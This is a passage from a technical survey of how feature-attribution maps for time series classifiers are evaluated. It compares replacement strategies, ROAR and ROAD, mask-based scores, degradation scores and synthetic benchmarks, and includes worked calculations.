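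Replacing a feature with random noise avoids using a fixed value, but the noise's mean and spread matter. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used the task's own noise, which is centred on zero. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* describes four options: a constant or Gaussian noise, each based on either the values at that time step or the whole dataset. A marginal draw copies the feature's value from another, randomly chosen sequence. A conditional draw, such as one from FIT's generator, produces a value that is plausible given the remaining features.

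These choices give very different results even on the three-element task. The table shows the expected number of predictions per million that change when the first element is replaced. The first network predicts from the sign of that element alone, and the second from the sign of the sum of all three informative elements. The figures are hand calculations using a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, not published results.

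| Replacement for the first element | Network using only the first | Network using all three equally |
|---|---|---|
| Task noise (mean 0, standard deviation 0.2) | 500,000 | 0.004 |
| Gaussian noise with that position's mean and spread | 500,000 | 29,000 |
| Marginal draw | 500,000 | 970 |
| Conditional draw | 0.6 | 0 |

The conditional draw fails on the first network. The other two informative elements reveal the class, so the new value comes from the same class as the old one and almost never changes the network's answer. A network that depends on a single element would therefore appear not to use it.

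### Interventional and conditional replacement

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that marginal draws are the right choice for attribution. They were responding to the theory behind SHAP, which defined the effect of dropping a feature with conditional draws but approximated them with marginal ones. Other researchers had set out to improve the approximation, which Janzing and colleagues thought would make SHAP worse.

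Their argument starts from what an intervention does. If someone fixes the features in a set $T$ and leaves the rest alone, the remaining features $X_{\bar T}$ keep their usual joint distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})]$$

The average on the right draws the remaining features from their joint marginal distribution, which preserves the dependence among them. So when we replace several features, we should take all their new values from the same donor sequence.

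Janzing and colleagues separate an object's true features from the numbers that a user feeds into the program. The true features may influence one another in the world, but only the numbers cause the output, and a user can set each one freely.

They show the difference between conditional and marginal draws with a function that ignores one of its inputs. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where both inputs are 0 or 1 and always equal. The average output is 1/2 and the output for $(1, 1)$ is 1, so the two Shapley values must add up to 1/2. With conditional draws, keeping only $x_2 = 1$ means that $x_1$ is also 1, so the output rises to 1. Each input therefore gets a score of 1/4, although $f$ never uses $x_2$. With marginal draws, $x_1$ gets 1/2 and $x_2$ gets 0.

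The same function produces the opposite error. If someone replaces only $x_1$ and draws the new value conditionally on $x_2$, the new value always equals the old one. The output never changes, so the only input that $f$ uses looks irrelevant.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two kinds of draw on linear models, where they took the true contribution of feature $j$ to be $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$. Marginal draws came closer to it, both on simulated data and on recordings from smartphone sensors. This result was guaranteed, because marginal draws give exactly that expression for a linear model, apart from sampling error. The function with the copied input is therefore a better argument for marginal draws than this comparison.

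Conditional draws are a legitimate way to test whether a feature adds information, rather than whether the network uses it. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish several meanings of "irrelevant". A feature is functionally null if the function doesn't depend on it anywhere, and conditionally null if it adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known. In one of their examples, the outcome is $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$ and the two features are always equal. Each is conditionally null because the other already determines the outcome, but neither is functionally null. They prove that the two meanings coincide when the outcome is an exact, sufficiently smooth function of the features and no feature is redundant. The distinction matters in synthetic tasks because their informative elements are often highly redundant.

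Marginal draws create combinations such as $(1, 0)$ that never occur in the data. The noise elements of the three-element task avoid this problem because they are independent of everything else. Marginal and conditional draws are therefore the same for them, and a sequence with newly drawn noise in those positions is as typical of the data as the original.

### How many features to replace at once

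For the network that adds up the three informative elements, the sum for a sequence of class 1 has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of $0.2\sqrt{3} \approx 0.35$. Replacing one element with the task's noise lowers the mean to 2, which is still 5.8 standard deviations above zero, so only about 4 predictions in a billion change. Replacing two lowers the mean to 1 and changes about 0.2% of predictions, while replacing all three changes half of them.

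With a million test sequences, replacing each element separately would almost certainly change no predictions for any of the three elements. The network uses all three informative elements equally, but a tester relying on these counts would conclude that it uses none. To detect this kind of redundancy, a tester has to replace features jointly or choose replacements that contradict the remaining features. The marginal draw contradicts the remaining features in half of all sequences, which is why it changes 970 predictions in a million while the task's noise changes practically none.

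Three elements have only seven non-empty combinations, so a tester can try them all, but 100 elements have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. A common shortcut is to replace elements in the order of an attribution map. *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (2023) does this, removing more and more values until the prediction changes. This works for redundant elements if the map ranks all of them near the top. If it ranks only one of them highly, the prediction changes only after many replacements, and the test alone cannot show whether the cause is a poor map or a weak replacement value.

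Another option is to replace every feature outside a group and see whether the network still gives the same answer. If it does, the group is sufficient for that answer, but the network may not normally use all of it.

### What the counts 1,956, 9 and 0 support

When Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced the three informative elements in turn, the GRU changed 1,956, 9 and 0 predictions in a million. They concluded that the GRU did not use the third element. The equally weighted network shows that a count of zero isn't enough to establish this, but the other two counts lend it some support.

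Suppose the GRU answers by the sign of a weighted sum, $w_0 x^{(0)} + w_1 x^{(1)} + w_2 x^{(2)}$, and scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1. With a standard deviation of 0.2 for each element, the sum also has a standard deviation of 0.2. Replacing the first element with noise leaves a mean of $w_1 + w_2$. A normal variable falls below zero 1,956 times in a million when its mean is 2.885 standard deviations above zero, and 9 times in a million when its mean is 4.288 standard deviations above it. So

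$$w_1 + w_2 = 0.2 \times 2.885 = 0.577, \qquad w_0 + w_2 = 0.2 \times 4.288 = 0.858$$

Together with the scaling, this gives weights of about 0.83, 0.55 and 0.02. These values come from a hand calculation and are not published. Allowing for chance in a count as small as nine puts the third weight between about 0.01 and 0.05. The weights also predict the reported count of zero for the third element. In this model the third element plays almost no part, which supports the authors' conclusion. No such weights fit the three counts if 0.2 is the variance, which is further evidence that 0.2 is the standard deviation.

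The table compares these weights with equal weights. It shows how many predictions per million are expected to change when the task's noise replaces one or more elements.

| Replaced elements | Equal weights | Weights 0.83, 0.55 and 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.004 | 1,956 |
| Second | 0.004 | 9 |
| Third | 0.004 | 0 |
| First and third | 1,950 | 2,900 |
| Second and third | 1,950 | 16 |
| First and second | 1,950 | 451,000 |
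| All three | 500,000 | 500,000 |

The fitted weights need careful interpretation because a GRU is not a weighted sum. A weighted sum with these weights would also make almost no mistakes on unaltered sequences, so it doesn't explain the reported accuracy of 98.94%.

The counts are also hard to reconcile with the reported errors. When a prediction turns from right to wrong, the output crosses 0.5, so if "average test error" means the average distance between output and label, 1,956 such changes in a million should raise it by about 0.001. The reported rise was 0.00009. The errors may come from a different set of sequences. If they don't, nearly half of the changes must have corrected wrong answers, and the fitted weights would be meaningless because the calculation treats every change as a new mistake.

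The GRU might also use the third element only as a backup, when the first two are weak or contradict each other. Single replacements test this only in part. If most of the 1,956 changes were new mistakes, the third element did not prevent them even though it still pointed to the right class, so it can't be a dependable backup. It may still have prevented other mistakes, which someone could test by replacing the first and third elements together and checking whether the count rises above 1,956.

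A stronger test is to replace the first two elements and leave the third, so that only the third carries information about the class. A network that doesn't use the third element would then be right half the time, so an accuracy reliably above 50% would show that the network uses it. The test could detect even a weight of 0.02, which would give an accuracy of about 55%, because the standard error with a million sequences would be only 0.05 percentage points. Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced only one element at a time.

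### Inputs unlike the training data

In that last test, the first two elements would lie near 0 and the third near 1 or $-1$. The GRU was never trained on such a sequence. An accuracy above 50% would show that it can respond to the third element, but it might do so only on sequences unlike those in training.

Off-distribution inputs can invalidate a test on real time series. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, describe classifiers whose probability for the predicted class fell from 1 to 0 after minimal replacements, whether or not the replaced values mattered. On such a classifier, replacing only the highest-ranked values would make any attribution map appear accurate.

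They recommend running the test twice, once replacing the highest-ranked values first and once replacing the lowest-ranked values first. If the output collapses at once both times, the replacement itself is probably responsible. If the output declines slowly and at the same rate both times, the map is probably no better than random. A rapid fall only when the lowest-ranked values are replaced first suggests that the map's ranking is backwards.

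This check can detect an unsuitable replacement but can't correct it. The three main remedies researchers have tried are retraining the network on altered data, filling in less conspicuous values, and including altered sequences in the original training.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues introduced the first remedy in 2019 under the name Remove and Retrain, or ROAR. It has four steps:

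1. Compute an attribution map for every input, in the training set as well as the test set.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked features in each input, usually with a constant.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set, then repeat with a larger share.

The new network was trained on inputs containing the constant, so the altered inputs are no longer unusual for it. If its accuracy falls quickly as the share of replaced features grows, this is evidence in favour of the map under ROAR.

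However, retraining measures how well a new network can do with the remaining data, rather than what the original network uses. For example, network B from the introduction uses only $x_2$, which matches the label nine times in ten, and ignores $x_1$, which always matches. A faithful map of B puts $x_2$ first. If a tester removes $x_2$ and retrains, the new network will learn to use $x_1$, and accuracy will rise from 90% to 100%. ROAR would count this against the map, although the map describes B exactly.

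Such a procedure tests whether a feature is what Raskutti and colleagues call risk-null, meaning that the best error a given type of model can achieve is the same with and without the feature. The answer can therefore depend on the type of model. In one of their examples, $x_2 = x_1^2$ and the outcome equals $x_2$. Removing $x_2$ loses no information, because $x_1$ determines it, but a linear model can no longer predict the outcome. Similarly, a retrained network may do worse even when the remaining features contain the same information, because it can't learn to extract it.

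Redundancy is a particular problem in text, where many words can indicate the same answer. Madsen and colleagues developed Recursive ROAR to deal with it. After each round of removal and retraining, they compute new attribution maps from the retrained network and use those to choose what to remove next.

The three-element task shows why this helps. If a network uses only the first element, a faithful map gives every other element a score of zero. Ordinary ROAR removes the first element, and the retrained network does just as well with the second and third. The original map scores the remaining elements equally, so the next removals are arbitrary and probably fall on noise. In the recursive version, a new map shows which of the remaining elements the retrained network uses. If the maps are accurate each time, the procedure removes all the informative elements within three rounds, and accuracy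 falls to 50%. But each round tests the attribution method on a different network, so the result describes the method across several networks and not the map of the original one.

Another flaw in ROAR is that the pattern of removed features can itself reveal the class, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. In their example, a network decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so the removed pixels are on the left in one class and on the right in the other. A retrained network can then classify the images from the position of the gap, so its accuracy barely falls and ROAR gives the good map a poor score.

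Rong and colleagues found that this leak was large on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained networks on the removal patterns alone, and some reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for networks given the complete images.

The same could happen with sequences. Suppose a map marks the first element in sequences of class 1 and the second in sequences of class 0, and the tester replaces the marked element with zero. Random noise is practically never exactly zero, so a retrained network could find the zero and determine the class from its position.

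### Filling gaps from the neighbours

To make the gaps harder to recognise, Rong and colleagues fill them with values that blend into the image. Their noisy linear imputation sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with double weight for the four that share an edge with it:

$$x_{i,j} = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{p \in E(i,j)} x_p + \frac{1}{12} \sum_{p \in D(i,j)} x_p$$

Here $E(i,j)$ contains the four pixels that share an edge with pixel $(i,j)$, and $D(i,j)$ contains the four that touch it only at a corner.

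A missing pixel's neighbours may also be missing, so there is one equation for each missing pixel, and the equations are solved together. Adding a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, prevents a network from learning to detect values that fit the equations exactly. The full procedure, Remove and Debias (ROAD), fills in missing pixels this way and runs the original network without retraining it.

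They ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 under different versions of the test. The table shows the rank correlation between pairs of rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Constant filling | Noisy linear filling |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked pixels first against lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest-ranked pixels first against lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
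| With against without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With constant filling, the different versions of the test produced almost unrelated rankings. With noisy linear filling, retraining changed the ranking little, and Rong and colleagues concluded that it was unnecessary. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

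ROAD takes much less computation, but agreement between two tests doesn't show that either is right. ROAD's main advantage for judging faithfulness is that it runs the network the maps are supposed to explain.

Replacing a missing value with the average of its neighbours also has a weakness on redundant data. It approximates a draw from the conditional distribution, because it infers the missing value from the remaining ones. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so the replacement for a single missing pixel is usually close to the original value. The test can therefore easily fail to detect that the network uses that pixel.

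For a sequence, the equivalent method replaces an element with the average of the elements on either side, or with a copy of its only neighbour at the start of the sequence. On the three-element task, this could even mislead a tester about which elements the network uses. If the first two elements are replaced this way, solving the equations gives both of them the value of the third. A network that uses only the first two would still answer correctly, and the tester would conclude that it had used the third.

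### Training with replaced values

According to Šimić and colleagues' survey of earlier work, Turbé and colleagues (2023) replaced values in time series with random draws from a normal distribution. They added the same noise to the training data so that the altered inputs would resemble what the networks were trained on. They used two public datasets and a synthetic one with known discriminative features and adjustable complexity. Their three networks included a bidirectional LSTM.

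Šimić and colleagues object that this is unrealistic for someone explaining an existing network. The objection matters less for a synthetic benchmark, where the designer trains the networks anyway. Unlike ROAR, this method uses the same network for the maps and the replacements, so the result applies to the network that the maps describe.

But the extra noise will probably change what that network learns. On ordinary sequences from the three-element task, a network gains almost nothing from using a second or third informative element. If noise sometimes overwrites the first element in training, a network that uses only that element will be wrong on half of those sequences, so training will favor using the others as well. This may help a designer who wants a network to use all the informative elements, but it also makes the network more redundant, so replacing one element at a time will reveal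 even less about what it uses.

### Comparing replacement methods on time series

In the broadest of these comparisons for time series, Šimić and colleagues tested 23 replacement methods and 12 attribution methods on five network architectures and five datasets. They replaced contiguous regions of each series rather than isolated values, and found that region size mattered less than the replacement method.

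The best replacement method depended on the dataset, on what the particular network had learned to rely on, and sometimes on the class, so a tester can't choose one by looking at the data alone. Šimić and colleagues therefore recommend using several quite different methods and replacing regions of about 2% to 5% of the series.

A small worked example illustrates the effect by ranking the same four attribution methods with each of two replacement methods. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a map consistently separates important values from unimportant ones.

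| Attribution method | Uniform random noise | Mean of the series |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.049 | 0.310 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.045 | 0.451 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.041 | 0.425 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.025 | 0.161 |

Feature ablation, a form of occlusion, ranks first when random noise replaces the features and third when the mean replaces them. To combine such rankings, Šimić and colleagues weight each replacement method by the square of the best score any attribution method achieves with it. The mean gets about 84 times the weight of the noise, so integrated gradients ranks first overall.

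The weighting is based on the idea that a good replacement should allow at least one good map to stand out, so it judges the replacement methods by the attribution methods they are supposed to test. If an attribution method uses the same substitute value as a replacement method, as occlusion with the mean does when features are replaced by their mean, the two may agree because they share an error, and the weighting would count that agreement in their favor.

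Researchers can check a replacement method on a synthetic task without using any attribution method, because they know which elements are informative and can replace all of them at once. If the network's accuracy then stays above chance, the replacement values must still carry information about the class, and the replacement method is unsuitable for that task.

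## Scoring maps against the known answer, and when scores disagree

To compare attribution methods over hundreds of sequences, researchers reduce each map to a score. Some scores compare the map with the ground-truth mask. Others measure how the output changes as researchers replace elements in the order the map ranks them. The two kinds of score can favour different maps, and even scores that use the same mask can disagree.

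### Four measures and two maps

These made-up maps are for a ten-step sequence in which the first three steps are informative. The scores in each map add up to 100.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 55 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Map B | 14 | 13 | 12 | 8 | 15 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 11 | 7 |

The simplest measure is the pointing game, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced for images. A map scores a hit if its highest value lies on a marked element, and a method's score is the share of its maps that are hits. Map A scores a hit because its highest value is on step 1, which is informative. The measure ignores the rest of the map, and a method can do well on it easily if the informative elements are always in the same place. On one collection of photographs,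 always pointing at the centre of the image was right 69.5% of the time. In the three-element task, a method that always highlighted the first step would be right every time without examining the network.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) introduced two measures that use more of the map. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total score that falls on marked elements. For map A it is $(55 + 2 + 1)/100 = 0.58$. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the $K$ highest-scoring elements that are marked, where $K$ is the number of marked elements. Map A's top three are steps 1, 5 and 9, one of which is marked, so its rank accuracy is 1/3.

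The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) considers the whole ranking. Going down the list from the highest score, precision is the share of elements so far that are marked, and recall is the share of all marked elements found so far. One common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each position where a marked element appears. In map A, the informative steps are in positions 1, 9 and 10:

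$$\text{AUC-PR} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{9} + \frac{3}{10}\right) = 0.51$$

A random ranking has an area roughly equal to the prevalence $\pi$, the share of elements that are marked. To compare masks of different sizes, researchers can correct for this:

$$\text{AUC-PR}' = \frac{\text{AUC-PR} - \pi}{1 - \pi}$$

A perfect ranking then scores 1 and a random one about 0. The corrected scores are too high for very short sequences. With three marked steps out of ten, random rankings have an average area of 0.45, not 0.30. For the 150-step series discussed below, the difference is only about 0.02.

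| Measure | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | miss |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| AUC-PR | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| AUC-PR, corrected | 0.30 | 0.48 |

Map A is better on the first two measures and map B on the others. Map A gives one informative step a very high score but ranks the other two last. Map B ranks all three near the top, but its scores are nearly even and its highest is on noise.

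The same conflict occurs with real networks. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) tested attribution methods on photographs with a box drawn around the main object. By the share of the total score inside the box, the plain gradient was best for one network, because a few pixels with extreme values dominated the sum. By the share of top-ranked pixels inside the box, the gradient scored 0.26, compared with 0.17 for random scores and 0.62 for the best method.

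### What a binary mask cannot judge

A mask has no signs, so scoring a map against it can't reveal the sign errors that the subtraction task exposes. Mass accuracy also requires positive scores, because negative ones could cancel positive ones in the total. Arras and colleagues therefore converted each pixel's three colour scores into one positive score. They tried ten ways of doing this and reported the best result for each method and measure, a choice that a user without a mask couldn't make. Keeping the signs causes a problem for AUC-PR, because an informative element with a strongly negative score drops to the bottom of the ranking.

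A mask also doesn't show how large each feature's effect is. Network C from the introduction computes $2x_1 + x_2$, and its gradient map is $(2, 1)$. The map $(1, 2)$ reverses these proportions but would still score perfectly on all four measures if the mask marked both features.

The most serious limitation concerns informative elements that the network ignores. Suppose a network reads only step 1 of the ten-step sequence. A faithful map gives that step 100 and every other step 0. If all the zeros share one place in the ranking, its AUC-PR is

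$$\frac{1}{3} \times 1 + \frac{2}{3} \times 0.3 = 0.53$$

This is lower than map B's 0.64, although map B gives its highest score to noise. Arras and colleagues say that their two measures do not require a map to cover the whole marked region. That is true of mass accuracy, which is 1 for the faithful map. But the faithful map's rank accuracy averages only 0.48 when ties are broken at random, because steps with a score of zero fill the other two places in the top three.

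The mask can also leave out something the network could use. *AnchorMoE* (2026) tests its maps on synthetic series with four channels, in which short patterns determine the class. In one dataset, the last channel also has a weak offset that depends on the class, which the mask doesn't mark. If a network learns to use this offset, a faithful map would lose points for highlighting it.

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) recommends taking the correct scores from the model itself, for example from the separate terms of an additive model, so that any mismatch comes from the attribution method. The drawback is that such models are already transparent, while most attribution methods are meant to explain opaque ones.

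### The degradation score

Without a mask, researchers usually judge a map by replacing elements. The degradation score, which *Restricting the Flow* proposed for images, does this in the two orders that Šimić and colleagues recommend, highest-ranked elements first and lowest-ranked first. If $p_i^{\text{high}}$ and $p_i^{\text{low}}$ are the probabilities of the original class after $i$ replacements, the score after $m$ replacements is

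$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(p_i^{\text{low}} - p_i^{\text{high}}\right)$$

The score ranges from $-1$ to 1. A positive score means replacing highly ranked elements did more damage, and a score near 0 means the order made little difference.

Unlike a mask-based measure, the degradation score depends on the network. Let the three informative elements all be 1 and let the replacement value be 0. One network gives class 1 the probability $\frac12 + \frac12 x_1$. Another gives it $\frac12 + \frac16(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$. Both are certain of the original sequence. After three replacements in each order, the degradation scores are:

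| Map | Network that reads step 1 | Network that reads steps 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Map A is better for the network that reads only step 1, and map B is better for the network that reads all three steps. The mask-based measures give the same results for both networks.

Signs also cause problems for the degradation score. Jang and colleagues point out that effects in opposite directions cancel when testers remove several important elements together, which favours maps whose top-ranked elements all push the output the same way. They demonstrated this with integrated gradients on a network that predicted deaths among hospital patients. The network kept 85.5% of its predictions when they masked the top 10% of elements ranked by signed score, and 97.4% when they ranked by absolute size, so the absolute ranking looked much worse.

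They then used the one-by-one removal measure from their Switch-Feature tests, with 50 elements:

$$\text{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left\lVert F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1}) \right\rVert_1$$

Here $x_k$ is the input after $k$ removals. On this measure, the absolute ranking did better (0.342 against 0.248). Jang and colleagues warn that a method could inflate the sum by alternating between positive and negative elements.

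Another variant keeps only the highest-ranked elements and trains a new network on them. *AnchorMoE* does this with the top 20% of time steps when it has no mask. The leak that Rong and colleagues found in retraining tests raises a map's score here. If the kept positions reveal the class, the map can get the best possible score even when the values there don't matter.

### A good average from one class

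An average degradation score can also hide large differences between classes. In their tests on real time series, Baer and colleagues subtracted a penalty for such differences. For two classes, the adjusted score is

$$\text{DS}_c = \overline{\text{DS}} - \frac{\alpha}{2}\left|\overline{\text{DS}}_1 - \overline{\text{DS}}_0\right|$$

They set $\alpha = 1$ and tested equal numbers of series from each class. With these settings, the adjusted score is the lower of the two classes' scores.

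On the FordA dataset, the penalty lowered the average score of one network's occlusion maps from 0.205 to $-0.001$ when zeros replaced the original values. One class must therefore have scored about 0.41 and the other almost zero. The average alone would suggest a moderately good method, although the test found nothing in half of the series.

This could mean that the maps really were worse for one class, or that the replacement test failed for that class. Real data have no mask to check the maps against, so the same researchers turned to synthetic series.

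### The eight synthetic datasets of 2025

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, they generated series of 150 steps from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each series also contained one pattern at a random position, and the pattern had one of four shapes:

- a level shift, which raises every value in the window by the same amount
- a bell-shaped pulse
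- a sine wave with a period of 10 steps
- a trend that rises steadily from zero

Within each dataset, the pattern had the same shape in both classes. In the amplitude datasets, the pattern lasted 60 steps in both classes and had an amplitude of 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1. In the length datasets, the amplitude was 2 in both classes and the pattern lasted 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1. Each of the four shapes had one amplitude dataset and one length dataset, which made eight datasets, each with 1,000 series for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing.

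They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime. Accuracy was at least 90% in every case except InceptionTime on the amplitude pulses, where it was 72%. They made maps with the gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion, and scored each map with the corrected AUC-PR and the degradation score. For the degradation score, they replaced as many steps as the pattern had with either zeros or Gaussian noise.

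The mask-based score was higher for the stronger or longer class in seven of the eight datasets, all except the level shift with a length contrast. In two datasets, it was more than double the other class's score. But the degradation score was higher for the weaker or shorter class in six of the eight.

The two scores were also only weakly related within each class, with average rank correlations ranging from $-0.18$ for the weaker class of the amplitude sine waves to 0.291 for the longer class of the length sine waves. The study concludes that the scores measure different aspects of attribution, and that a replacement test doesn't necessarily show whether a map locates the pattern.

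These headline results combine both networks, which behaved differently in the detailed results. The table gives the published figures averaged over the three attribution methods and, for the degradation score, over both replacements as well. Each cell lists the weaker or shorter class first.

| Dataset | ResNet: mask score | ResNet: degradation | InceptionTime: mask score | InceptionTime: degradation |
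|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude, sine | 0.23, 0.43 | 0.50, 0.07 | 0.20, 0.63 | 0.37, 0.43 |
| Amplitude, trend | 0.09, 0.15 | 0.43, −0.04 | 0.34, 0.49 | 0.14, 0.41 |
| Length, pulse | 0.19, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.25, 0.67 | 0.12, 0.42 |
| Length, sine | 0.24, 0.33 | 0.56, −0.01 | 0.35, 0.50 | 0.26, 0.34 |
| Length, trend | −0.01, 0.03 | 0.17, −0.08 | 0.22, 0.29 | 0.16, 0.14 |

For ResNet, the two scores favour opposite classes in all five of these datasets, but for InceptionTime they favour the same class in four of the five. Using the two kinds of score therefore doesn't always lead to a contradiction, and much of the contradiction must come from what ResNet learned or how it responds to replaced values.

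### Why the scores might disagree

**The attribution method may be wrong.** It may highlight steps that have no effect on the network and miss steps that do. Such errors should usually lower both scores, so they are a weaker explanation than the other possibilities when the mask score is low and the degradation score is high.

**The network may use only part of the pattern.** A network needs only the edges to detect a level shift, and the study suggests that its maps for level shifts concentrated there. Correcting for prevalence doesn't make the scores of such maps comparable between classes. By a rough calculation, a map that ranks six steps at the edges first and everything else at random would have a corrected AUC-PR of 0.28 for a 30-step pattern and 0.19 for a 60-step one, even though it identifies the edges equally well in both.

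**The absence of a pattern may be evidence.** A 30-step sine wave differs from a 60-step one in that it stops earlier. To recognise the shorter class, a network must detect that the next steps contain no wave. A faithful map could highlight those empty steps, which count as errors under the mask. If replacing them changed the prediction, the map would get a low mask score but a high degradation score. ResNet's maps often had this combination of scores for the shorter class.

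The background may also have carried information because the researchers standardised the series, rescaling them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If they did this for each series separately, a stronger pattern would make the rest of the series less variable. For the amplitude sine waves, the standard deviation of the background would be about 0.91 in class 0 and 0.75 in class 1. A rule that used only this difference could classify roughly nine series in ten correctly, although the mask marks none of the background.

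**Replacing values with zeros may mislead.** After this rescaling, zero is the mean of the series, which can differ from the background level. For a 60-step level shift with an amplitude of 2, the background would average $-0.57$ and the raised section 0.86, so a zero matches neither. Zeros also make a series less noisy, which could make it look more like the stronger class. This would help explain why ResNet's class 0 predictions changed so easily, but it can't be the full explanation, because Gaussian noise produced a similar imbalance in ResNet without making the series less noisy.

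### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Each series in the study is the sum of known background noise $n$ and a known pattern $f$, so a tester can remove the pattern at any step by restoring the original $n_i$, or add it at a step where there was none. This is a cleaner intervention than replacing values with zeros or fresh noise. The benchmark of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues relies on the same kind of removal.

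The tester would have to keep the mean and standard deviation from the original rescaling. Recomputing them after removing part of the pattern would change every other value in the series.

| Explanation | Further measurement | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The method is wrong | Redraw the noise at highly ranked unmarked steps; separately, remove the pattern from low-ranked marked steps | The noise makes no difference, but removing the pattern does |
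| The network uses part of the pattern | Remove the pattern from all low-ranked marked steps together, then from the highly ranked ones | Only the highly ranked steps matter |
| Absence is evidence | Extend the pattern into the empty steps beside it | The prediction moves to the longer class, and the map had highlighted those steps |
| The replacement misleads | Repeat the degradation test, restoring the background instead of using zeros | The difference between the classes shrinks or reverses |

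More than one explanation may hold for the same network, so the tester should make these measurements separately for each class. To check whether the spread of the unmarked steps matters, the tester could also rescale only those steps in class 0 so that their spread matches class 1. If this changed many predictions, the mask would be incomplete for that network.

*GRAIL* (2026) compares two replacements by scoring every attribution method twice, once with a neutral replacement that is unlike ordinary data and once with newly generated values meant to look ordinary. If a method ranks well with only one of them, its result may depend on the replacement. Like the 2025 study, *GRAIL* tests InceptionTime rather than a recurrent network.

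### Repeating the study with recurrent networks

It is unclear whether an LSTM or GRU would show the same disagreement. ResNet and InceptionTime apply filters along the whole series, while a recurrent network has to carry information forward to its last step. Repeating the study would require training LSTMs and GRUs several times on each of the eight datasets and reporting accuracy for each class. The differences between ResNet and InceptionTime are a good reason to report results for each architecture separately.

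The 2025 study placed the pattern at random positions and averaged over them, which would hide any effect of position. In a recurrent network, gradients for early steps can vanish, as the experiments with blocks of signal showed, so the gradient's mask score might fall as the pattern gets farther from the end of the series. Grouping the test series by that distance would show any such drop without extra training.

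A network that reads from left to right can't distinguish a 30-step wave from a longer one until the wave has stopped. If it uses the absence of further wave as evidence, the important empty steps come after the wave, and changing them should affect its output more than changing the empty steps before it. A bidirectional network could use the empty steps on either side.

### Shared software for synthetic tests

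Baer's Python package xaitimesynth, released in March 2026, would make such a study easier to set up. The user chooses a pattern for each class and a background, such as Gaussian noise, a random walk or a seasonal cycle. The package then places the pattern at a fixed or random position and records the mask. It also handles series with several channels, and users can save a dataset's definition in a short text file so that others can regenerate the data.

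The package includes all four mask-based measures described above, as well as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random marked element outranks a random unmarked one. Map A scores 0.33 on this measure, worse than the 0.5 expected by chance, although its corrected AUC-PR is above zero. Researchers who report only one of these measures should therefore choose it before they see the maps.

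The package doesn't train networks, produce attribution maps or run replacement tests, so users need other software for those steps. Baer's comparison lists Captum and Time Interpret as offering both attribution methods and replacement-based measures. Time Interpret also has mask-based measures but doesn't generate synthetic data.

Baer acknowledges Rawal and colleagues' objection to fixed masks, and warns that if the generator accidentally gives the classes different signal statistics, high accuracy no longer shows that the network relies on the pattern. The package's example standardises its series, so users should compare the mean and spread of the unmarked steps between classes before training a network. They could also train a classifier on those steps alone and check that it does no better than chance.
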